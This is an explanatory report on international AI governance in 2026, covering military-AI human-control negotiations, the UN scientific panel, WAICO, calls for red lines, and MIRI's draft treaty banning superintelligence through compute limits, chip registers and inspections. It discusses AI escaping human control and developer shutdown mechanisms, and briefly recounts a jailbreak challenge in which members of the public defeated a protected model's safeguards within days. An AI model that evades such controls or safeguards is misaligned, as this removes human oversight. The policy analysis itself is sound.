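A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has tried voluntary texts instead, but support from the largest powers has fallen. China endorsed the first declaration, in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 countries, including the United States, backed the next in Seoul in 2024, but China did not, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. In La Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* lists Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine among them. Neither the United States nor China signed, even though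 the text was not binding.

### Seconds to approve

If a warship's radar detects a missile nine kilometres away, flying towards the ship at 300 metres per second, the crew has 30 seconds before impact. If the computer takes ten seconds to classify the object, and the ship must fire at least ten seconds before impact, an officer has ten seconds to approve the shot. In that time, the officer can read a symbol on a screen and press a button, but can hardly check whether the computer is right.

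The navy could instead let the captain switch on an automatic mode for an hour, within a fixed area and only against fast objects heading for the ship. No human would approve each shot, but the captain would have had time to consider which civilian aircraft use the area and whether the mode was worth the risk.

Governments disagree about which of these arrangements keeps a human in control. Supporters of "meaningful human control" generally expect a person to exercise continuing, analytical judgement, and neither arrangement offers much of that at the moment of firing. Other states, including France, Germany and Sweden, hold that the right kind of human involvement depends on the context. In 2025 the chair asked delegates whether people can exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). The December draft suggests they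 can, since it lists limits on area, duration and targets among the ways of keeping control.

Some governments want states to have even more discretion. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states should choose the forms and methods of control for themselves. That would let two countries operate the warship in opposite ways and both claim to have kept the promise. Türkiye said at the United Nations session on the final report that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use.

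Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argue that the law of war already implies human judgement and control. On that view, every state is already bound, regardless of the outcome of the Geneva talks. The United States regards human judgement and control as useful guidance for complying with the law, so in its view a state that complied in another way would not break the law.

An approval button can also affect whether the rules apply. Under the December definition, a hurried click might count as human intervention and take a weapon outside the draft. The chair closed part of this gap in September by explaining that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, so a drone with an approval button and a mode that bypasses it would seem to be covered. He also explained that a weapon is autonomous if it finds its own targets within a category such as tanks, but not if officers have picked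 out a particular enemy formation for it to attack.

The definition excludes software that only recommends targets, because such software does not attack anything. Yet human review may be under the most pressure at this stage. During the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran, according to the Post, a chatbot made by Anthropic helped US forces pick out almost 1,000 targets. One team reviewing 1,000 targets in turn over that period would have had 86 seconds for each, while 20 teams sharing the work would have had almost half an hour. The total therefore does not show that anyone rushed. The negotiators deleted the provision that covered the review of AI-identified targets.

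### Whether a promise is worth making if nobody can check it

Suppose two countries agree that a person must approve every drone strike. An inspector could not confirm compliance by taking a drone apart, because the same hardware can wait for approval or attack without it, depending on the software. The owner could show the inspector one version of the software and load another when a war begins. Nuclear inspectors at least have material to measure. Even an honest log of approvals would record only that somebody pressed a button. No nuclear power is likely to let a rival study how it would order a launch.

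In Gan's game, the chance of timely discovery had to reach about 32 per cent. It may be close to zero for a promise to keep military decisions with humans, so such a promise holds only where governments do not want to break it. They probably do not want to break it for nuclear launch, because a leader who gives that decision to a machine loses power and risks a war started by a fault, whatever the rival does. The Lima statement is therefore credible, but mainly because it commits governments to so little.

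Battlefield weapons are different because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, while a drone that needs no link will get through. After the summit in Spain, BTW Media reported that Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, had called the result a "prisoner's dilemma", which has the same structure as Gan's game.

The usual reply is that a declared norm works even without inspectors. An ICRC disarmament adviser makes this argument in Huxiu's *致命自主武器管控谈判破裂，美俄联手删除人类审查条款* (2026), a Chinese commentary. The adviser says the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions set a standard that even countries outside them hesitate to violate. A norm on human control could work through ordinary military procedure: lawyers would check for human control when reviewing new weapons, instructors would teach the norm, and manufacturers would design controls around it. An officer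 ordered to bypass the approval step would have a rule to cite.

American policy gives this argument some support. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and Tan notes that several of its provisions resemble those that disappeared from the UN text. The United States had adopted similar safeguards without a treaty. But in June 2026 Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, and by late September the government had not published the new version. An international commitment would not have stopped him from changing the directive, but it would have given other governments grounds to ask for an explanation.

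The landmine treaty has been a less reassuring precedent since five states withdrew in 2025. Those states at least had to announce that they were leaving, whereas a country could stop asking its drone operators for approval without telling anyone.

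## Plans for a world AI institution

No organisation checks the promises that China and the United States have made about military AI. For civilian AI, governments and academics are building or proposing several organisations. These range from a panel of scientists that gives no advice to a consortium that alone could develop the most advanced systems, but only the weaker ones exist so far.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

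The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325 of August 2025 created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a draft from the previous month, limits both to non-military AI. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by a large majority and over strong American objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

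*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's first report. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The report estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. It also finds that AI agents' capacity for software tasks is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind.

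The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, arguing that advice would politicise the panel's role as a source of evidence. If the panel had endorsed a compute threshold, for example, governments that opposed one would have had a reason to dispute its figures. But the report warns that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, and a minister who accepts that warning gets no help in choosing what to do. The UN's climate panel offers a possible middle way, since it compares the likely effects of different policies without prescribing one.

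The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, alongside companies, academics and civil society. Six months of consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. In these, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computers and trained people. Most other groups put safety first.

The Dialogue can't give orders to states or anyone else. Its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel has three years.

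### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has moved faster. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Unlike the UN resolution, the agreement is a treaty. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai.

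SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, including a few that joined late. Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, Japan, India or any EU country. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry counted 38 members by 9 November.

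Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. The agreement covers only civilian AI. The organisation is to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, train people, coordinate technical standards and governance rules, and encourage open-source projects. The functions he lists don't include inspecting data centres or penalising members.

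A Council of member states makes the decisions, by consensus if it can. If every effort at consensus fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 29 members, the quorum would be 20, and if all 20 voted, 14 members, less than half the membership, could decide for everyone.

The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first to do so. Magliveras worries that in an organisation with three members, two would make a quorum and one vote might carry a decision. Because decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast, that could happen only if the other member present abstained.

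How much this matters depends on what the Council decides. A vote to run a training course in Nairobi places no obligation on members that don't take part. But Magliveras thinks the organisation could eventually adopt legally binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty, and then an outvoted member would have a real grievance. It could withdraw on at least one year's notice but would still have to pay what it owed.

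Refusing could also become difficult even if no vote is held. If a country trained its engineers through the organisation and built its public services on Chinese models found there, switching to another country's standards would be expensive, regardless of the position its delegate took in Shanghai. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO's open membership will lead to genuine pluralism or to adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice.

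### Calls for binding oversight

Campaigners want something much stricter. In September 2025, more than 200 experts and public figures signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Unlike earlier open letters on AI, it sought binding rules, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had signed an earlier statement on AI risk but did not sign this one.

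The call left negotiators to decide what the red lines should be. This probably made it easier to sign, since people who want a ban on self-replicating AI may disagree about mass surveillance, but it also postponed the hard part, which is agreeing on the lines. By early December 2026, governments had no binding agreement on any red line.

A year later, Finland and Norway led a call by governments, which the office of the President of the Republic of Finland (2026) published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had endorsed it when it was launched on 21 September. They asked companies to develop safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution"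 that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The word "binding" does not appear in the text, although some press reports described the text as a demand for binding international oversight. It refers to exploring an institution, which falls well short of founding one.

The clause about thresholds is more original because it would tie a consequence to a technical finding. Governments would meet if tests showed that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability. A meeting is a very mild consequence, and a government that dislikes it can send a junior official. But someone would still have to define the threshold, run the test and get access to the model, and the call does not specify who.

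Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further the same week, telling the General Assembly that states should explore "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He also suggested that AI may need a body that does some of the work of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The ITU issues technical recommendations that become compulsory only if states write them into their own law, while the IAEA sends inspectors. A framework convention could start with ITU-style recommendations and add inspections in a later protocol, if the parties ever agreed to one.

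In November, nine companies and the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed a declaration in Paris. Under the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories will work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training. The declaration leaves safety standards with national authorities and gives no outside body the power to order a shutdown.

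Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, though the American government did not. A company cannot make a treaty on its country's behalf, but it can give evaluators access to its models. For testing, its signature may therefore be more useful than that of a government with no frontier developers.

### Four academic designs

The best-known proposal is an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA, whose staff visit nuclear sites, check states' declarations and report to governments. For AI, inspectors might check how data centres use their chips and whether companies have tested their models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and favours a treaty with a compute threshold. Developers above the threshold would face audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits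 and, going well beyond inspection, could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

A joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre, would pool money and computers rather than enforce rules. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), by the legal researcher Jianyun Huang, explains how CERN separates politics from science. A council of member states sets the budget and programme, while a scientific committee evaluates the experiments. Each state contributes according to its national income. A shared laboratory could give smaller countries access to research they could not afford alone. It would not by itself slow an AI race, because every member could go on building AI at home, and it might speed one up by training more people to build powerful models.

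*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an organisation that certifies countries. It would check whether a government's oversight of AI met international standards, and leave the licensing of companies to that government. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them.

If a country has no law on testing, the organisation refuses to certify it, and even a careful AI company there loses its foreign customers. The company then has a strong reason to lobby for such a law. The design borrows from the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering and so makes foreign banks wary of them.

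In Gan's game, a country gains 0.7 by advancing if its rival pauses and 0.4 if its rival also advances, so a trade penalty worth more than 0.7 would remove the incentive to advance in either case. But the United States and China would be the hardest countries to penalise, because everyone else wants to buy their AI and hardware.

The most radical of the four is the *Multinational AGI Consortium* proposed by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The consortium would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its members would impose a moratorium on all other advanced AI development in their territory, but would allow narrow systems, such as a program that only reads medical scans. They would jointly support the consortium and share its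 benefits fairly. The proposed International Superintelligence Agency, by contrast, is part of a draft treaty that would prohibit anyone from building superintelligence.

A single secure project would have no rival to race against, so it could take its time over safety. It would also concentrate an extraordinary amount of power, and a mistake there could affect everyone. Hausenloy and his co-authors explicitly set aside whether governments would agree to a moratorium. Any country that stayed out could lawfully continue its own projects.

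In all of these plans people make the decisions, even where they would rely heavily on technical tests.

| Institution or plan | Who decides, and how | Evidence used | Can a state refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts issue findings but no recommendations | Their assessment of the research | Yes, by ignoring the findings |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments and others discuss; no binding decisions | The panel's reports | Nothing to refuse |
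| WAICO | Council of members, by consensus or else two-thirds of votes | No inspections among its listed functions | Can leave on a year's notice |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | Each government for itself | Independent testing, perhaps checks by a new institution | Yes |
| Paris Declaration | Each government and company for itself | Companies' disclosures and outside evaluators | Yes |
| Singapore's framework convention | Its parties, under rules not yet negotiated | Possibly a body like the ITU or IAEA | Can decline to join |
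| Inspectorate (IAEA model) | A board of states, usually by majority | Inspectors' reports and states' declarations | Can decline to join; members must admit inspectors |
| Joint laboratory (CERN model) | A council with one vote per state | The laboratory's scientists | Yes, and can build AI alone |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | The organisation certifies; members restrict trade | Reviews of each country's oversight | Yes, but loses trade |
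| Single consortium (Hausenloy and co-authors) | Member states together | The consortium's own research | Outsiders can; members must stop rival projects |

### The American and Chinese positions

The obvious objection to these plans is that the two countries with about 90 per cent of the computing power counted by the UN panel want different things. At the UN in September, Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). A White House adviser had earlier spoken about adoption and economic growth at the Dialogue in Geneva. The United States prefers looser groups that it leads. One is Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips and rare earths, whose non-binding declaration had 24 signatories after a summit in June. At that summit, the United States and 34 other countries backed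 a pro-growth approach to AI.

China presents itself as the defender of multilateral cooperation. When it announced that it had ratified the WAICO agreement, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun promised practical cooperation and capacity-building for the global South. SESEC traces the organisation back to a 2023 Chinese initiative that stressed national sovereignty and AI development under a UN framework. None of this suggests that China would let foreign inspectors into its laboratories. Neither country signed the Finnish-Norwegian call or the Paris Declaration.

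The rivalry has not split other countries neatly into two camps. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the WAICO agreement and the Finnish-Norwegian call. India stayed out of WAICO partly because its rival Pakistan joined and partly because it sees European regulation as a model, according to the Hungarian university site Ludovika. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the IAEA in 1957 despite the Cold War, but the agency's first task was to promote nuclear energy, and stricter inspections came later.

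Balakrishnan thinks it is too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry and the money involved, but he compares safeguards to the brakes that let someone drive a fast car safely. This may persuade a government that expects to continue AI development, but it is less reassuring to anyone who thinks the leading developers should stop. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants every country to license AI developers now and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. A large market such as the EU could do this without waiting for the US or China, but a small country would have much less leverage.

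### Unequal members and slow bodies

Any world institution must also decide how to weight votes. If every state has one vote, a two-thirds majority can consist entirely of countries with no frontier developers. These countries have a good claim to be heard, since AI built elsewhere will affect them, but the United States is unlikely to let them regulate its companies.

Weighted votes could let one state control decisions. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* notes that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank have used them from the start. If votes on AI were allocated by computing power, the United States would hold 75 per cent of them and could meet a two-thirds threshold alone, while China, with 15 per cent, could not block anything. Requiring separate majorities among the leading AI powers and the other members would avoid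 both results but make deadlock more likely.

Huang similarly complains that the IAEA's members often reach deadlock because they are at different stages of development. The agency also took more than three and a half years to set up, from Dwight Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 to the start of its work in July 1957. If the AI trend in the UN panel's report continued for that long, agents' capacity for software tasks would grow between 70-fold and 1,700-fold.

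WAICO went from proposal to signature in only a year, perhaps because its members take on so few obligations. Huang proposes a framework convention, which would establish an institution early but would not guarantee that states agree on later protocols in time.

The International Civil Aviation Organization uses a quicker method. It sets safety standards, and under Article 38 of its founding convention, a state that departs from one must notify the organization of the difference. Huang credits this rule with the standards' near-universal adoption, because other states can see who is not complying. Under a similar rule for AI, a government could reject a new testing standard but would have to tell the others.

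## A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants a treaty that halts AI development at a fixed point instead of supervising it. Its researchers expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction, so their plan would ban superintelligence and police the steps towards it. The plan has two versions, neither of them a government proposal. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It warns that its writers are not versed in international law and that its numbers are guesses. The second version is an appendix to a MIRI paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025).

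Both texts define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether a model can do this, so the working rules deal with things inspectors can count, such as computing operations and chips, and with research, which is much harder to police.

### Fifteen governments or two

The versions differ most over who is in charge. The website draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all parties, a 15-member Executive Council and a technical secretariat under a Director-General. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on the Executive Council, and the other ten members serve two-year terms. No member has a veto. The paper replaces this structure with a coalition run by the United States and China, which may admit others to their council. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects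 who builds advanced AI, and that rules are easier to update when few governments have to agree.

| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members, mostly deciding by majority | The US and China at first, each with a veto |
| Medium-sized training runs | May start if the agency does not respond within 30 days | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
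| Training methods | No approved list | Only techniques on an approved list |
| Short-notice inspections | A council majority | Every council member |
| Amendments | No party may object | The council alone decides |

The last row should worry every country except the two founders. The draft treaty would let the United States and China rewrite its terms, while other members could only suggest changes. A country that joined would be consenting in advance to whatever the two later agreed.

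Under the website draft, all five permanent members could vote against a decision and still lose ten to five, which none of them is likely to accept. But vetoes would also cause a problem, because China could block an inspection of a Chinese site. To compensate, the paper proposes that the United States and China each run their own checks through their intelligence services, and that the technical staff be required to share everything they learn with both countries.

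### Counting operations

The compute thresholds are the same in both texts. States must ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before the runs start. Smaller runs need no permission. Further training of an existing model has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty could not recall those copies, but it could limit how much people improve them.

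A common rule of thumb estimates the computation needed to train a language model as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is more than six times the ceiling, so the ban applies. Reporting the run would not make it legal, but the agency could grant an exception for something it considered safe, such as medical software. The developer could get under the ceiling by cutting the training text to about 2.4 trillion tokens or shrinking the model to about 11 billion parameters. It would then have to report the run. If the 70-billion-parameter model already existed when the treaty took effect, its owner could keep using it and train it on up to about 240 billion more tokens.

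Training runs of this size were not unusual even in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. They set the ceiling below both to allow for improvements in training methods. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they limit training compute, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger.

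The If Anyone Builds It draft's rules for the middle band amount to licensing, although the commentary describes them as reporting without approval. A developer must hand over its training code and give agency staff supervised access to its data. The agency can refuse a run if it cannot see enough of the data, extend its review as often as it likes, and pause training if the model shows worrying abilities.

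### Finding the chips

The treaty measures hardware in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility declared to the agency. Within 120 days, each state submits a register of the location, type and number of its chips, which it updates every 90 days. It must give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as working until the agency certifies its destruction. Private owners can keep their chips and continue running existing models.

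Sixteen chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They would need more than 12 years to train the 70-billion-parameter model, which 10,000 chips could train in about a week. Small clusters can therefore stay outside the register, at least as long as training methods don't improve.

The agency would also track new chips from the factory onward. This is feasible because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines needed to make them. Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, which would give them a strong reason to join.

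Inspectors would continuously check how declared chips are used, by installing cameras, measuring power and rerunning the work operators report. The agency could also require chips that enforce limits themselves. If the agency could not tell what a cluster was doing, the owner would have to switch the cluster off.

### A committee for dangerous ideas

Limits on computation would fail if researchers kept finding ways to build more capable AI with less computing power. Both texts therefore restrict research into more efficient AI chips, more capable or efficient training methods, and training spread across many small sites. A Research Controls division, with a representative from each party, classifies this research as controlled or banned. Controlled research can continue under monitoring, but states must stop banned research and may not fund, teach or publish it. National agencies would punish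 offenders.

Suppose a doctoral student in Toronto finds a way to train language models with half the computation. The website draft restricts any improvement in the efficiency of frontier methods, so it clearly covers her discovery. The paper restricts methods that "dramatically reduce" the computation required to develop systems approaching superintelligence. The division would decide whether a reduction by half is dramatic. If it banned the work, she could not publish it. She could ask the division to reconsider, but neither text gives her an independent tribunal.

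The agency would verify the ban by interviewing researchers and placing auditors in organisations it considers high-risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. The website draft also calls for monitoring the whereabouts of researchers who have worked on restricted topics. The paper drops this and calls for monitoring only their employment.

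### From a complaint to an air strike

A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to it directly. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the complainant can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit modeled on those in the treaty on chemical weapons. If the council agrees, the accused must open the site within 24 hours. Both states must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year unless the council raises the limit.

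If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They are supposed to be a last resort, and a state that takes one must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is gone.

Any party with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence may act without the council's permission when it thinks this is necessary and proportionate. The council reviews the action afterwards, and the other parties promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression. The party that decides whether the evidence is good enough may therefore be a rival of the country it attacks.

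The legal basis is also doubtful. Both texts invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and stretch it to pre-emptive action. The article allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Parties could perhaps agree not to complain about strikes on one another, but states outside the treaty would not have agreed to this. The commentary points out that governments have used force against weapons programmes anyway, as Israel and the United States did against Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. That does not show that such strikes are lawful.

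### Thirty days under a new threshold

If waiting would pose a security risk, the plan lets one official, the Director-General, immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of clusters that states must register, and the boundaries of restricted research. Each change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

In a hypothetical case, someone leaks a method that halves the computation needed to train a capable model, and the Director-General lowers the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²³ FLOP the same day. A company in São Paulo is halfway through a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which it was free to start because the agency did not respond to its report within 30 days. Brazil must now halt the run, and only the agency can let it resume.

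Under the website draft, the council has until 31 March to approve the change. If it cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of members present and voting. If all 15 members vote, eight can keep the lower ceiling. The quorum is ten, so six are enough if five members stay away. Brazil may not have a seat on the council.

If the council rejects the change or does nothing, the old ceiling returns and the company restarts a month late. Ending the emergency measure when the council deadlocks is a sensible safeguard. But the draft doesn't stop the Director-General from issuing the same change again on 1 April, or limit how large a change can be. The council could dismiss the Director-General, but that requires a two-thirds majority, which is ten votes if all 15 members take part.

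In the paper's version, the lower ceiling remains in force after the 30 days only if both the United States and China accept it. Either country can also veto the technical staff's decisions, though it is unclear whether it can do so during the 30 days. Brazil would have no vote unless the two countries had admitted it to the council.

Until the change lapses, Brazil can refuse it only by breaking the treaty. Refusing could be dangerous because both texts presume that training above the limits without explicit authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence, and credible evidence of such an attempt permits protective actions. If Brazil let the company finish, one official's decision would have turned a lawful project into a possible military target within an afternoon.

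The If Anyone Builds It commentary defends the arrangement because it is fast and because technical experts may not trust governments to settle technical questions. It acknowledges that leaders may hesitate to delegate so much. The Director-General is a person with expert staff, so the treaty delegates decisions to a technical body rather than a technical system. Even so, a parliament that ratified the treaty would have approved a ceiling that someone else could replace without asking it.

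A state that wants to leave the treaty must invoke the usual clause on extraordinary events, give 12 months' notice, and use the year to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Even after it leaves, other states may take protective actions against it if they find evidence that it is building superintelligence.

### When to lift the limits

Neither text has an end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift the restrictions once researchers have spent years solving problems of AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project for further development. Meeting these conditions could take decades.

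Finke examines the question more closely for an agreement between China and the NATO countries to limit training computation. None of the arms control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey defines when its purpose has been fulfilled. They mostly cover what happens if a party wants to leave early.

Finke judges possible conditions for raising the limit by accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, in that order of importance. A condition is accurate if it reflects whether the risks have really fallen, even when companies are trying hard to satisfy it on paper. It should also preserve states' sovereignty, allow everyone to tell when it has been met, and have a successful precedent.

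| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

If the limits end on a fixed date, everyone can tell when it has arrived, but the date gives no information about risk, and developers can spend the wait preparing to race. A run of years without incidents is better evidence, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident.

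Progress in safety is the most accurate condition. A council of experts could judge it, but deciding what to ask them is difficult. They could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. Finke's worry about sovereignty applies to this estimate, since governments may not share the experts' overall view of AI risk. The council could instead judge whether researchers have solved a list of specific problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

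Narrow tests can mislead too. Finke describes one in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Finke therefore recommends a limit that lasts five years, which would give a new organisation time to propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. The conditions would have to deal with AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.

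Under MIRI's plan, the ceiling stays if the United States and China cannot agree to raise it. Under Finke's, deadlock favors a government that wants to resume development, because it only has to refuse an extension and wait for the pause to end. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt that it would be enough.

Finke's withdrawal period is also shorter, at four months. If a country outside the agreement bought enough chips to train at the limit and started building a data centre, the parties would have time to leave before it caught up, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. With MIRI's 12-month period, they would stay bound for eight months after the data centre opened. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

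### Objections to the plan

Scher and colleagues argue that a government would struggle to hide a very large data centre, because its size and electricity use make it easy to find. They think intelligence services can probably locate those with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. Whistleblowers might expose other projects, and every party would have to offer them asylum. But clusters of under 100 chips may be quite hard to find, and 100 chips could reach the ceiling in 117 days. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A hidden run at the ceiling would not produce superintelligence with 2025 methods, so the register probably provides reasonable protection at first. They admit that they can't predict how well it would work over decades.

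MIRI proposes denying chips to states that stay outside the treaty, then imposing sanctions on them, and finally using force. It expects nearly every country to join once the United States and China have, because of their influence and because members keep access to AI hardware. That seems plausible for countries that import all their chips. But it depends on the United States and China agreeing first, and MIRI acknowledges that neither is worried enough to do so.

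The paper calls restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea, and defends its research ban only as necessary. It explicitly permits work on applications such as drug discovery, provided the work does not advance general abilities. This exemption would protect a chemist more than the student in Toronto. The paper also concedes that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but it argues that a handful of people in control of superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom.

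The hardest objection to answer is that AI training keeps getting more efficient. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, developers could match the prohibited 70-billion-parameter model without exceeding the ceiling after about 20 months. After a little over four years, a training run small enough to need no permission could match one at the original ceiling. The agency could lower its thresholds, but it would have to lower the size of the clusters it monitored at the same rate. Starting from 16 H100s, it would be tracking single chips after two and a half years.

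Scher and colleagues accept this arithmetic and give it as their reason for restricting research. The whole plan therefore depends on the research restrictions, which are the hardest part to verify. A few people with ordinary computers could look for a better algorithm, and satellites could not detect their work.

Existing models may also do some of this research. The authors wrote that, as of August 2025, models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much, which let them concentrate on training. At the growth rate the UN scientific panel reports, agents' capacity for software tasks would grow five- to sixteen-fold between then and December 2026. If agents can improve training methods, inspectors would have to monitor how people use existing models, which the authors expect to require more invasive checks.

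### Campaigns for a ban

The idea of a ban has nevertheless moved from research papers into politics. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. By September 2026 Andrea Miotti, who had co-written the 2023 proposal for a single world AI consortium, was urging governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (Miotti, 2026).

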